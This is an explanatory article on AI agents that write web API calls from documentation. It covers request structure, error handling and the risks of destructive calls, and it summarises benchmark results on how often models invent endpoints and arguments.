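# AI agents that write their own API calls from documentation: reliability, error recovery and the risks of unchecked execution

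## What it means for an agent to write its own API calls

An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or an action from another. Most large online services have a web API, which other programs reach over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. A travel app, for example, can add a flight to someone's calendar by sending a request to the calendar's API. Ordinarily, a programmer has already read that API's documentation and written and tested the code that builds the request, and the app sends the same kind of request every time.

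An AI agent can write API calls in place of a programmer. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. Some agents choose from a short list of functions that a developer prepared. Others read an API's documentation, write a request and send it to the live service, and quite possibly nobody has ever tested that request. The agent may also write a different request on the next run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its engineering advice that conventional software gives the same output for the same input, while an agent can respond differently from identical starting conditions.

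### The parts of an API call

An API call is one request to an API. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, give language models several hundred small tasks that each need one call. A sample task is to create a secondary calendar in Google Calendar, with the name "Example Calendar" and the time zone of Los Angeles. Sent over HTTP, a correct call looks roughly like this, with a placeholder for the credential:

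```
POST /calendar/v3/calendars HTTP/1.1
Host: www.googleapis.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "summary": "Example Calendar",
  "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"
}
```

POST is the method, which marks the kind of operation. The other common methods are GET, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. The address consists of the server's name and a path on that server. The method and address together identify an endpoint, which is one operation of the API. Both are needed, since GET and DELETE on the same address do very different things.

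The lines under the first one are headers, which carry information about the request. The `Authorization` header holds the credential, here an access token. Google issues this string once a user has granted access, and whoever sends it can act with that user's permission. Each access token has scopes, which set what it permits. Google's reference page for this endpoint lists one scope, covering calendars in general. A newer version of the page lists three, any one of which is enough, so the documentation changes over time even for a call this short.

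The body follows the headers and contains the arguments in JSON, a text format of names and values. Arguments can also go in the path (for instance, the ID of a calendar to delete) or in the query, the part of an address after a question mark. The calendar call has no query, but a search of GitHub, the code-hosting service, puts all its arguments there: `/search/repositories?q=calendar&sort=stars`.

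In this example, the field for the calendar's name is `summary`. A model that relies on common sense will write `name` or `title`, and either would be an invented argument, one that the API does not define. The table of properties on Google's reference page lists only `summary`. The `timeZone` field appears only in the code samples further down, so an agent that reads only the table will miss it. A machine-readable description from Google defines both fields and marks `summary` as required when a program creates a calendar.

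The most widely used standard for such descriptions is OpenAPI. An OpenAPI specification lists a web API's endpoints, the arguments each one takes and the responses to expect, in a form that software can process. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entry for GitHub's repository search, in which `q` is a required string, `sort` is optional with four permitted values, and `order` is optional with two. A program can check a draft call against such an entry before the agent sends it. Specifications can be very long, though. The one for Slack, a workplace chat service, has more than 20,000 lines.

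### The loop, step by step

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the API calls the model writes, returns the results and may block or retry a call. For the calendar task, one turn of this loop goes as follows.

1. The agent looks for the documentation. It may search the web, open a page that the user supplied or query an OpenAPI specification, until it has an endpoint that seems to fit.
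2. The model composes the call: method, address, arguments. Mistakes such as `title` for `summary` enter here.
3. The harness adds the access token and sends the call. It can first check the call against a specification, or stop and ask a person. After this step, prevention is over.
4. The server returns a status code, a three-digit number for the outcome, usually with a response body. If the call succeeded, the body describes the new calendar and includes its ID. The harness adds all this to the text that the model works from.
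5. The model decides what to do next. It can report success, correct the call, send it again, go back to the documentation, ask the user or give up.

Real tasks take several rounds of calls, and many of the calls only gather information. Carey's *Code Mode* gives an example from Cloudflare, a company that runs network and security services for websites. A user asks an agent for protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. The agent reads the documentation, searches a specification of more than 2,500 endpoints for the ones that concern firewalls, and looks up the permitted values of one field. It then lists the site's existing rules, finds suitable ones, and fetches their settings. An agent that had not listed the rules first might well have created duplicates.

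### Prepared tools, generated tools and free-form code

How much of a call the model writes depends on what the developer has put between the model and the API.

With prepared tools, the model writes very little. A tool is a function, with a name and a list of arguments, that the harness offers to the model. For a weather tool, the model supplies the tool's name and a city, and code that a programmer wrote and could test builds the HTTP request. The model cannot reach an endpoint that has no tool, though it can still choose the wrong tool or the wrong city. In exchange, the developer gives up coverage. Mastouri and colleagues count 51 tools on GitHub's official server for agents, against more than 600 operations in GitHub's API.

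Generated tools close that gap. GitHub's repository search and the matching tool are so similar, down to the permitted values of each argument, that a program can generate the tool from the OpenAPI specification, and it can do the same for every other endpoint. The harness can still check each call against a list of arguments. But nobody has decided for each endpoint whether an agent should be able to use it, so operations that delete things become tools too. Any error in the specification also passes into the tool. The list of tools also gets long. Cloudflare puts the full set of tool descriptions for its own API at 1.17 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text, not access tokens), more than the most advanced models could take in at once when Carey wrote in early 2026.

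The remaining option is to let the model write requests or code freely. Cloudflare's server gives the model only two tools, one to search the specification and one to execute code, and both take JavaScript that the model writes. The model can call any endpoint and chain many calls in one piece of code, so protection has to come from limits outside the code. Cloudflare runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no file system and, by default, no access to outside servers. It also restricts the access token to the permissions the user approved when connecting, but the code can still do anything those permissions allow. An agent with an ordinary command line has even more freedom, because it can send any request to any server with whatever credentials it finds on the machine.

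Free-form code also changes when the model sees results. When a model calls tools one at a time, it sees each result before making the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends code partly because intermediate results can stay out of the model's view, which saves time and money. But the code may then make a second call before the model has seen the response to the first, so any error in between is handled only by what the model wrote in advance. Anthropic also lists sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring as burdens that direct tool calls avoid.

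The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which services offer tools to agents, is compatible with all of this, which causes some confusion. Anthropic launched it in November 2024, and by July 2026 downloads of its developer libraries had passed 400 million a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under the current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness requests a server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a schema of arguments for each. The model picks a tool, the harness sends the call, and the server carries it out, typically by calling a web API. Servers must validate the inputs, and a person should always be able to deny a call. A tool can be a weather lookup with one argument or Cloudflare's sandbox for arbitrary code, so knowing that an agent uses MCP reveals almost nothing about how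 freely it can write its own API calls.

### Reading, writing and destructive calls

A read call, such as a GET request for next week's events, only returns data, while a write call, such as the one that creates "Example Calendar", changes something on the server.

Calls that write data also differ in whether they are idempotent, meaning that they have the same effect whether the server carries them out once or several times. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for HTTP, defines PUT as replacing whatever is at an address with the content of the request, so a second identical PUT changes nothing further. Deletion is also idempotent. If a program deletes a Google Calendar event twice, the second call returns an error, but the event stays deleted. Creating a calendar is not idempotent, because sending the example call twice leaves the user with two calendars called "Example Calendar".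 Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that makes them carry out a repeated request only once.

A destructive call deletes or overwrites data, and may be impossible to reverse. Deleting a calendar is destructive, and so is a PUT that replaces a long event description with a short one. An idempotent call can still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong calendar. The HTTP standard lets each server decide whether a DELETE destroys the underlying data or only removes access to it, so whether the owner can recover the data depends on the service.

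The HTTP method is at best a clue to which calls are dangerous. By Maninger and colleagues' count, Slack's API has 174 endpoints, of which 95 use POST and 79 use GET. None uses DELETE, so any deletion in Slack has to use another method. The method is even less informative in MCP, where the sample that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with its July release uses POST even to call a search tool.

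An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent, and the harness can use these labels to decide, for instance, whether to show a dialog before running a tool called `delete_file`. MCP treats an unlabeled tool as not read-only, possibly destructive and not idempotent. The labels are only hints, as the project acknowledged in a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

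### What the status code tells the agent

Codes from 200 to 299 mean success, those in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and those in the 500s indicate a problem on the server. The table draws on *Handle API errors*, Google's error guide for the Calendar API, except for 503, which that guide omits. *Google Error Codes*, by NetIQ, a software vendor whose product connects to Google's APIs, describes 503 as a temporary fault.

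| Code | Usual meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Bad Request | A required field is missing or a value is invalid | Read the message and change the call; resending it is useless |
| 401 Unauthorized | The access token is invalid or has expired | Obtain a new access token |
| 403 Forbidden | The credential does not permit this action | Stop, or ask someone who can grant permission |
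| 404 Not Found | Nothing exists at this address, or the user has no access to it | Check the address and any IDs in it |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The sender has exceeded a rate limit | Wait, then retry |
| 500 Internal Server Error | Something unexpected went wrong on the server | Wait, then retry, with care if the call writes |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The service is temporarily down or overloaded | Wait, then retry, with the same care |

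The usual way to wait is exponential backoff, in which the pause grows after each failure.

In practice, the same status code can call for different responses. *403 Forbidden*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, gives the example of a request to delete a user that carries a valid access token. The server returns 403 with a message that deleting users requires the administrator role, so retrying won't help. In Google Calendar, however, 403 can also mean that the user has hit a rate limit, in which case the agent should retry after a pause. The agent can tell the two cases apart only by reading the response body. For 404, Google suggests exponential backoff, but this doesn't help an agent that has invented the address, because the endpoint still won't exist when it retries.

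A 500 error is harder to handle after a call that writes data, such as one that creates a calendar. The server may have failed before or just after creating it, and the status code does not indicate which.

Success codes can also be misleading. Under the HTTP standard, a server can return 202 when it has accepted a deletion but not yet carried it out. More commonly, the call is valid but wrong. If the agent had written `America/New_York`, for example, Google would have created the calendar and returned the normal response. A silent failure is a call whose response looks normal although the result is wrong or the action did not happen.

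### Three questions about a live call

Anyone who lets an agent write to a live system needs to know three things. The first is whether the call is right, which requires a real endpoint, real arguments and the values that the user meant, which no specification contains. The second is whether the agent reads the error correctly when a call fails, and whether its second attempt repairs the damage or adds to it. The third is what limits the harm when a wrong call succeeds. For "Example Calendar", the harm is a stray calendar that the user can delete in a few seconds. But an access token with Google's general calendar scope, which is enough to create that calendar, also lets the agent delete the user's other calendars.

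## How often models write correct calls, with and without documentation

Since 2023, researchers have measured how well models write API calls, usually by giving a model a short task and scoring the single call it writes. Scores range from 0% to above 90%, depending largely on how often the API appears in the public code that models train on and whether the prompt contains the right page of documentation. These patterns are more useful than the percentages, which come from 2023 and 2024 models and are a poor guide to how often a current agent makes mistakes.

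### Kinds of error

The task of creating "Example Calendar" can go wrong in at least six ways:

| Error | Example | Does the call break the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong endpoint | Calling the endpoint that adds an existing calendar to the user's list | No |
| Invented endpoint | `POST /calendar/v3/createCalendar` | Yes |
| Missing argument | Leaving out `timeZone` | Only if the argument is required |
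| Invented argument | `title` in place of `summary` | Yes |
| Argument of the wrong type | A list of names, where `summary` takes a single string | Yes |
| Wrong value | `America/New_York` | Usually not |

The names that models invent tend to look plausible. *AutoFeedback* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the mistakes that models made on four collections of API tasks. Some were misspellings, such as `user_login` for `userLogin`. Others had roughly the right meaning but did not exist in the API. When asked how much aspirin was left, a model wrote `find_aspirin_number()`, but the real function was `list_medicines(name='aspirin')`.

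The models in that study were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). All of them had the documentation in the prompt, but the most common type of error was choosing the wrong function from it. Such a call is still valid, so a check against the specification would not catch the error.

Models can fill in wrong values when users leave out information that a call requires. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) of 27 papers, describes an experiment in which models tended to make up a plausible value for the missing information instead of asking for it. If the user had not mentioned a time zone, for example, a model might have filled in Los Angeles.

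### How researchers score a call

Running a call to check whether it is correct has two problems. A wrong call could change or delete real data, and a good-looking result doesn't prove that the model chose the right API. More than 40 models on the hubs that the Gorilla project studied can classify an image, so a test that only checks whether the image was classified would accept calls to many of them.

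Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, therefore compared the code itself, using syntax trees. A program parses the call into a tree, with the function at the root and its arguments as branches. Take this call, which loads an image classifier:

```
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The tree's root is `torch.hub.load`, and the branches compared are the repository and the model's name. The comparison skips `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional. The program then looks for the same tree in a database of known APIs. If it finds the one the task required, the answer is correct. If it finds a different one, the model has chosen the wrong API. If it finds no match, the model has invented an API.

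Maninger and colleagues built WAPIIBench, a benchmark for web APIs that scores the request the code sends instead of the code itself. The model completes a JavaScript snippet that uses Axios, a popular library for sending HTTP requests. A test environment runs the snippet, intercepts the request before it leaves the machine and records its method, address and arguments. Two snippets that look different but send the same request get the same score.

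The environment then compares each part of the request with a reference answer and separately checks the request against the API's OpenAPI specification. Together, the checks distinguish a real but wrong endpoint from an invented one. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, drafted the reference answers with access to the full specifications. The researchers reviewed all the tasks and corrected 58.

A call counts as correct only if every part of it matches the reference, so an extra optional argument makes it fail even where the service would have done what the user wanted. The scores also leave out whatever an agent might have learned from an error message, because calls are intercepted before any server responds.

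### Early results: Gorilla

Gorilla is now mainly of historical interest, but it contained most of the findings that later studies repeated. Its 1,645 APIs come from Torch Hub, Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, which host machine-learning models. Each call is a Python function that loads a model from one of these hubs, which makes it simpler than a web request. GPT-4 wrote ten instructions for each API without naming it.

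Patil and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 with and without documentation. They also further trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on pairs of instructions and calls. The resulting model is also called Gorilla. In the table, the first number is the share of correct calls and the number in brackets is the share of invented calls.

| Model | Documentation in the prompt | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
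|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 39% (37%) | 20% (37%) | 18% (79%) |
| GPT-4 | Best match from a keyword search | 35% (11%) | 16% (16%) | 34% (37%) |
| GPT-4 | The correct page | 66% (1%) | 85% (11%) | 56% (38%) |
| Gorilla, trained without documentation | None | 59% (7%) | 72% (11%) | 84% (5%) |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | The correct page | 67% (0%) | 91% (7%) | 94% (2%) |

Without documentation, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on every hub. The scoring on Hugging Face was more lenient for GPT-4, which only had to name the right category of model. However, the researchers split the instruction-call pairs between training and testing, so an API in the test could also have appeared in training with a different instruction. The scores therefore show that a small model can memorize a fixed catalog, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a model can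 call an API it has never seen.

The keyword search used BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, and inserted only the top page into the prompt. With that page, GPT-4 invented far fewer calls on all three hubs, but its accuracy fell on two of them. On Torch Hub, calls to a real but wrong API rose from 25% to 53%, presumably because GPT-4 followed the page it was given. A stronger search method, built on an OpenAI model, raised GPT-4's accuracy on every hub, to between 44% and 59%.

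On Hugging Face, the model trained without documentation fell from 72% accuracy to 11% when keyword search gave it poor pages. The version trained with documentation got no calls right when the prompt contained no page.

Even when given the correct documentation page, GPT-4 invented 38% of its calls on TensorFlow Hub.

### Web API calls from memory

WAPIIBench has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four web APIs. Slack and Asana (a project-management service) account for 341 of them, Google Calendar for 37 and Google Sheets for 17. In the 2025 tests, the prompt named the API but included no documentation, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

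Maninger and colleagues ran each task in two versions. In one, the snippet breaks off after `axios.` and the model writes the whole call. In the other, the method and address are given, and the model only fills in the arguments. They tested 21 open models from the CodeT5+, StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder, Code Llama and Llama 3.1 families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The best open model, Code Llama 70B, got 30% of the tasks right when it wrote the whole call and 40% when it was given the endpoint. GPT-4o got 60% and 77%.

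Many of the errors were in the addresses. Among the open models whose code ran, 32% to 72% of addresses were correct, while 14% to 39% were illegal, meaning they weren't in the specification. The rest were real addresses for other operations. For GPT-4o, 78% were correct and 9% illegal. Most models got more than 80% of methods right, but there are only a few methods to choose from, and nearly all endpoints use GET or POST.

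Even when open models were given the correct endpoint, 6% to 31% of the arguments they wrote were illegal. The researchers concluded that the models had more trouble identifying the right argument than giving it the right value.

The Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models scored 0% on whole calls because almost none of their code ran, which had little to do with their knowledge of APIs. Qwen2.5-Coder mostly failed to continue the snippet, and Llama 3.1 skipped the method. When the endpoint was already in place, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B rose to 37%, close to the best open model's score.

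The scores also depended on details of the setup. In 2026 the same group repeated the test after adjusting the prompt and the software. GPT-4o's score with the endpoint supplied dropped from 77% to 59%, which put it behind GPT-4o mini at 63%. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B rose from 37% to 47%. Given shifts this large, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### Adding documentation to the prompt

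An agent would normally look up the endpoint. The simplest way to help it is to put the whole specification in the prompt, but Slack's is about 126,000 tokens, more than most models in the 2025 tests could handle. The usual alternative is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant pages and adds only those to the prompt. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever built for OpenAPI specifications.

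1. It divides the specification into chunks, one per endpoint. Retrieval systems often cut text at a fixed length, but the description of an argument is useless once it has lost its endpoint. The software also copies in any definitions that the specification keeps elsewhere.
2. It turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It stores up to five embeddings per endpoint. One might cover only the path and description, for example, and another the arguments as well.
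3. It turns the task description into an embedding too, and searches for the closest matches.
4. It inserts the five best endpoints into the prompt in a compact format, and cuts the text off at about 8,000 characters.
5. The model writes the call.

In that format, the endpoint for creating a calendar would look something like this, where a question mark means that an argument is optional:

```
// POST /calendars
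// Create a secondary calendar
type CreateCalendarRequest = {
  body: {
    summary: string    // Name of the calendar
    timeZone?: string  // Time zone of the calendar
  }
}
```

The search worked well, ranking the right endpoint first for 75.7% of the tasks and in the top five for 95.2%. If the models had used the retrieved documentation perfectly, missing documentation would have caused errors in only about one task in twenty.

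The table gives the results for five of the models when they wrote the whole call, without retrieval and with it.

| Model | Right endpoint | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% → 94% | 58% → 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% → 91% | 39% → 37% |
| Code Llama 70B | 59% → 88% | 30% → 42% |
| Code Llama 13B | 50% → 86% | 18% → 4% |
| StarCoder 1B | 21% → 74% | 3% → 22% |

All five models chose the right endpoint far more often, but two wrote fewer correct calls. Maninger and colleagues report that the correctness of whole calls rose by an average of 113% across the open models. This relative figure appears to average each model's own gain, so weak models such as StarCoder 1B, which improved about sevenfold, raise the average. The average share of fully correct calls rose from 13% to 22%. When the prompt already included the endpoint, retrieval lowered correctness by an average of 3%, also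 in relative terms.

The researchers attribute this to models treating the inserted documentation as a list of things to include. Asana has an optional argument, `opt_pretty`, that formats the response for human readers during debugging. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in every chunk of documentation, and models kept adding it even though the prompt told them to leave out unnecessary arguments. When GPT-4o was given the endpoint, the share of its arguments that were unneeded rose from 1% to 6% with retrieval. Retrieval helps mostly by identifying the right endpoint, so a model that already has the endpoint doesn't get that benefit but still sees the irrelevant arguments.

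Unneeded arguments can't be the only problem, though, because GPT-4o mini also became worse at filling in values. When it wrote whole calls and named an argument correctly, it gave the right value 96% of the time without documentation and 81% with it.

It is hard to tell from these scores how much the extra arguments matter in practice. The scoring marks a call wrong for including `opt_pretty`, which a user would never notice, just as it does for a wrong calendar ID. Other optional arguments can change what a call does, so an evaluation meant to measure harm would have to separate the two kinds of argument.

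The benefit of retrieval was much clearer for invented endpoints and arguments. Retrieval cut the share of GPT-4o's calls with an invented endpoint from 15% to 1%. When the open models were given the endpoint, retrieval cut the share of their calls with an invented argument from 39% to 15% on average. Constrained decoding, which blocks invented arguments as the model writes, cut that share to zero.

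The 395 tasks are artificial, so the group also built a small set from real code. They found 277 JavaScript files on GitHub that use Axios and kept 18, excluding those that made no suitable call or used an API without an OpenAPI specification. These files yielded 28 tasks on 11 APIs, including GitHub, YouTube and Google Maps. They gave the model the original file up to the call, with anything that revealed the answer removed.

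Without documentation, the open models that produced working code got the whole call right 47% of the time on average in the real-code tasks, compared with 13% in the artificial ones. Retrieving documentation changed the real-code average by less than one percentage point. It reduced invented endpoints modestly and invented arguments by more than half. There were only 28 real-code tasks, so one answer shifts a model's score by almost four points, and several tasks needed no arguments beyond those in the address. Still, chance seems unlikely to explain a 34-point gap. The researchers suspect that real code mostly uses popular APIs in familiar ways, so the models had seen similar calls in training.

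### Common and rare APIs

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how much familiarity with an API matters. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, contains 622 tasks for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The models called these services through Python libraries, which build the HTTP requests. The researchers counted how often each API occurs in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code on which some models train. They classed an API as rare if it occurred at most 10 times and common if it occurred more than 100 times.

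A call counted as valid if it matched a dummy copy of the right function, with every required argument and no unknown ones. The test didn't check the arguments' values, so it was more lenient than WAPIIBench. GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of the tasks with common APIs and 39% of those with rare ones. StarCoder2 15B dropped from 89% to 25%, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the smallest model in the study, dropped from 79% to 5%.

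A high score on well-known services is therefore no evidence that a model can call an obscure one. The rare group is probably closer to a company's internal API or an endpoint released last month.

The researchers then added documentation. The model drafted a call, and a retriever searched for documentation that resembled the draft. To test the effect of imperfect retrieval, they set the retriever to return a single page, which was the right one exactly half the time. GPT-4o's results were as follows.

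| Documentation | Common APIs | Rare APIs | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 39% | 66% |
| Always one page, correct half the time | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| One page, only when the draft looks doubtful | 94% | 55% | 75% |

Always adding a page helped with rare APIs but sharply lowered GPT-4o's performance on common ones. Both scores ended up near 50%, the retriever's own hit rate, which suggests that GPT-4o mostly followed whatever page it received, even for APIs where it had written valid calls without help. In a separate test with StarCoder2 3B, documentation hurt performance on common APIs unless the retriever was right more than 80% of the time. Returning two or more pages instead of one recovered some of the loss. That may be one reason WAPIIBench's retriever, which supplied five endpoints and nearly always included the right one, did less harm.

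The remedy in the last row of the table is to retrieve documentation only if the function in the model's draft doesn't exist, or if the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 80%. With this rule, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of the tasks with common APIs and about half of those with rare ones. Jain and colleagues found that the other large models they tested also did better overall with this rule than with constant retrieval.

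They also tested which parts of the documentation matter, using StarCoder2 3B and always taking the text from the correct page. Without documentation, 42% of the model's calls were valid. Giving it only the function's name raised this to 53%. Adding a list of the arguments, for about 53 tokens in all, raised it to 87%, and the full documentation, at 685 tokens, added only two points. The lenient scoring favors the short version, because a model can pass without choosing sensible values, and the explanation of what a value means is often in the longer text.

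### Newer models and unfamiliar APIs

None of the benchmarks above includes a model released after 2024, so they don't show how often a current frontier model writes a correct call to an unfamiliar API when it has the documentation. Even the WAPIIBench follow-up, from July 2026, used GPT-4o as its upper bound, and its open models were all base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Newer models could plausibly be much better at ignoring an irrelevant page or an optional argument.

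The tests also differ from how an agent works. Apart from the draft in CloudAPIBench, the models had one attempt, and none could open a second documentation page or learn from an error message.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) has a design that comes closer. Its agents write commands in Bash, a language for the command line, and send requests to local copies of Slack, Google Calendar, Box (file storage) and Linear (a tracker for software projects). The copies offer the same APIs and return errors in the same form as the real services. There are 224 tasks, and each agent attempts every task under three conditions, three times each:

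- With no documentation, the prompt gives only the service's name and base address, so the agent has to find endpoints by trying them.
- With relevant documentation, it also contains the specification of the service in question, at roughly 3,200 to 10,000 tokens.
- With all documentation, it contains the specifications of all four services, about 22,300 tokens, most of which the task doesn't need.

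Comparing the last two conditions tests whether irrelevant documentation still misleads a model when the right page is included. The design is less suited to measuring performance on unfamiliar APIs, because Slack and Google Calendar are among the services models are most likely to remember. A cleaner test would use an API released after the model's training ended, or one the researchers invented.

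## Turning documentation into rules that a call must obey

Because a model can ignore documentation in its prompt, software can turn the documentation into rules and block any call that breaks them. The software can generate a tool for each endpoint, so that the model only fills in arguments, or it can enforce the specification token by token while the model writes the request. Both methods depend on the documentation being correct, and a call that follows the rules may still not do what the user meant.

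### From endpoint to tool

Generating a tool from an OpenAPI specification is mostly copying. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that takes four steps.

1. It names the tool after the endpoint's `operationId`, a label in the specification. One endpoint of FreshService, a help-desk product, becomes `getApiV2Tickets`.
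2. It collects the arguments from the path, query and body into a single schema, with each argument's type and whether it is required.
3. It builds a description for the model from the specification's text about the endpoint and its arguments.
4. It adds code that puts each argument back in its proper place, attaches the credential and sends the request.

For the calendar task, the model would see roughly this:

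```
{
  "name": "calendars_insert",
  "description": "Creates a secondary calendar.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "summary": {"type": "string"},
      "timeZone": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["summary"]
  }
}
```

The model no longer writes the method or address, so it can't invent an endpoint. It might still write `title` instead of `summary`, but the harness can compare the arguments with the schema and reject the call.

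Most tools that developers write by hand do little more than this. Mastouri and colleagues analyzed 114 official MCP servers and found 87 in which every tool calls the company's web API. In 80 of those, the tools only pass the call on. They also had OpenAPI specifications for 42 servers, and about 90% of the tools they could match to a specification corresponded to exactly one endpoint.

Developers contribute by choosing which endpoints a server offers. The median server offered 19% of its API's endpoints. Across all 42 APIs, the servers covered 19% of GET endpoints but only 7% of DELETE endpoints.

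AutoMCP, Mastouri and colleagues' generator, imitates the selection with a filter. It drops endpoints that are deprecated or destructive, or that handle authentication, authorization, settings or user management. AutoMCP also merges some pairs of endpoints, such as one that lists items and one that fetches a single item. Together these steps reduced the median number of tools per API from 73 to 49. However, the filter keeps any endpoint that also has a label outside the dropped categories. For example, a call that deletes calendar events could pass the filter because it is also labeled as event management.

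### How many generated tools work

Mastouri and colleagues generated tools for 77 APIs, without the filter, and tested a sample of 2,190 tools. Claude made the calls, but the prompts named the tool and supplied valid values, so this tested the tools rather than the model. A tool passed only if the server accepted the call and the researchers could confirm the intended effect, with a second call if necessary.

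In total, 76% of the tools worked. The failures were concentrated in 18 APIs. In 15 of these, all or most of the sampled tools failed, because one wrong line in a specification can break every tool made from it. The table lists the causes. Some APIs had several defects, so they appear in more than one row.

| Defect in the specification | APIs | Tools affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong authentication details | 8 | 416 | Apaleo (hotel software) omits the address that issues access tokens |
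| Unusable server address | 7 | 149 | ADP (payroll) gives a placeholder, `{{service-root}}` |
| Undocumented header or token prefix | 5 | 121 | Notion (note-taking) requires a version header that its specification omits |
| Endpoint wrongly marked as public | 2 | 24 | Notion's server demands a credential to retrieve a page |
| Wrong argument type | 1 | 4 | GitLab (code hosting) lists a project ID as a number, but the server accepts text |

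Tools for well-known services also failed. All 81 sampled tools for GitHub and all 151 for Stripe, the payments company, failed because of the authentication details.

The researchers then added a repair step called SpecFix. It uses fixed rules to compare the specification with the company's documentation for human readers, and GPT-4.1 then confirms each mismatch and writes a small correction. With these repairs, 94.2% of the tools worked. GitHub and Stripe account for more than half of the gain, so the improvement for a typical API is smaller. The number of APIs in which every sampled tool worked rose from 59 to 67.

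SpecFix found 19 of the 20 defects it was meant to find and repaired 16 correctly. In two of the failed repairs, the documentation didn't contain the server's address, and GPT-4.1 filled in a dummy example.com address instead of leaving it blank. The repairs also broke 10 working tools by requiring credentials that the server didn't always need.

Most of these defects are easy to notice. If the credential is wrong, every call fails, and a developer will find out on the first test. An outdated specification can be harder to spot when only one endpoint or argument has changed. The study doesn't separate outdated specifications from ones that were always wrong, because its test detects only that the specification and the live server disagree.

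### When the documentation is free text

Many APIs have no specification, only web pages written for people. *ToolFactory* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected the documentation of 167 free APIs, covering 744 endpoints. GPT-4o rated only 24 of the APIs as fully organized. Most of the rest had the necessary information somewhere, but often without clear labels or examples. The researchers chose APIs that need no credentials, which rules out the most common defect in the study by Mastouri and colleagues.

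They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to convert such a page into a structured list of endpoints and arguments. Training left the model's own parameters fixed and adjusted only 20 artificial tokens placed before the documentation, which replaced about 570 tokens of instructions. Ordinary code then turned each entry into a Python function. The table gives the results for 34 documents kept out of training. The researchers called every tool with an example value, and GPT-4o judged whether the response contained real information or an error message.

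| Source of the structured list | Tools generated | Tools that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, with one worked example | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, with one worked example | 44 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5, with an enforced output format | 84 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 66 | 26 |
| Reference list, written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 117 | 50 |

The last row matters most because it shows that fewer than half of the tools worked even when they came from the reference list, so better reading of the pages would not have solved the problem. Ni and colleagues name wrong argument values as the main cause, but their evidence is imprecise. For the reference list, they attribute between 19 and 56 failures to wrong values, up to 18 to missing details in the documentation and up to 32 to the server. The ranges are wide because the cause of an error is often unclear from the response.

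Documentation may call an argument "ID" without explaining which database's IDs it accepts. Ni and colleagues encountered this problem with databases of glycans, a class of complex sugars. They took 92 working tools, hid the example values and tried to find replacements that worked. Borrowing values from similar arguments in other tools succeeded for 33 tools, while GPT-4o's guesses succeeded for 17. A value passed if it produced a sensible-looking response, which is a reasonable way to learn an argument's format. But an agent that guessed this way during a real task could retrieve data about the wrong molecule.

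The code around a tool can also hide errors. A sample tool in *ToolFactory* searches for Pokémon cards by name. If the server returns any status code other than 200, the tool resends the request without the search term and returns whatever comes back. The agent could then receive a list of unrelated cards with no sign that its search had failed.

### Filling in a working tool

A working tool still needs the right arguments. Bandlamudi and colleagues tested whether agents can supply them, using 88 endpoints from three business applications. A model generated calls for each endpoint, and models then rewrote those calls as requests in ordinary English. For each request, an agent had to pick the right tool from a set of similar ones and fill in its arguments.

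The test used only the 629 requests that most accurately described the intended call. Mistral-Large completed 53% of them without error and Llama-3.1-405B completed 35%. Both models date from 2024. They chose the wrong tool in at most 3% of cases, but Mistral-Large gave an argument of the wrong type in 20% and a wrong value in 18%. For Llama-3.1-405B, both figures were around 45%. Some of these errors were trivial, such as writing "John Doe" where the request had "john doe".

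Runs were also error-free more often when the request was a stilted list of arguments (92%) than when it sounded most natural (65%). Tests that spell out each argument therefore probably overstate how well an agent will do with real users.

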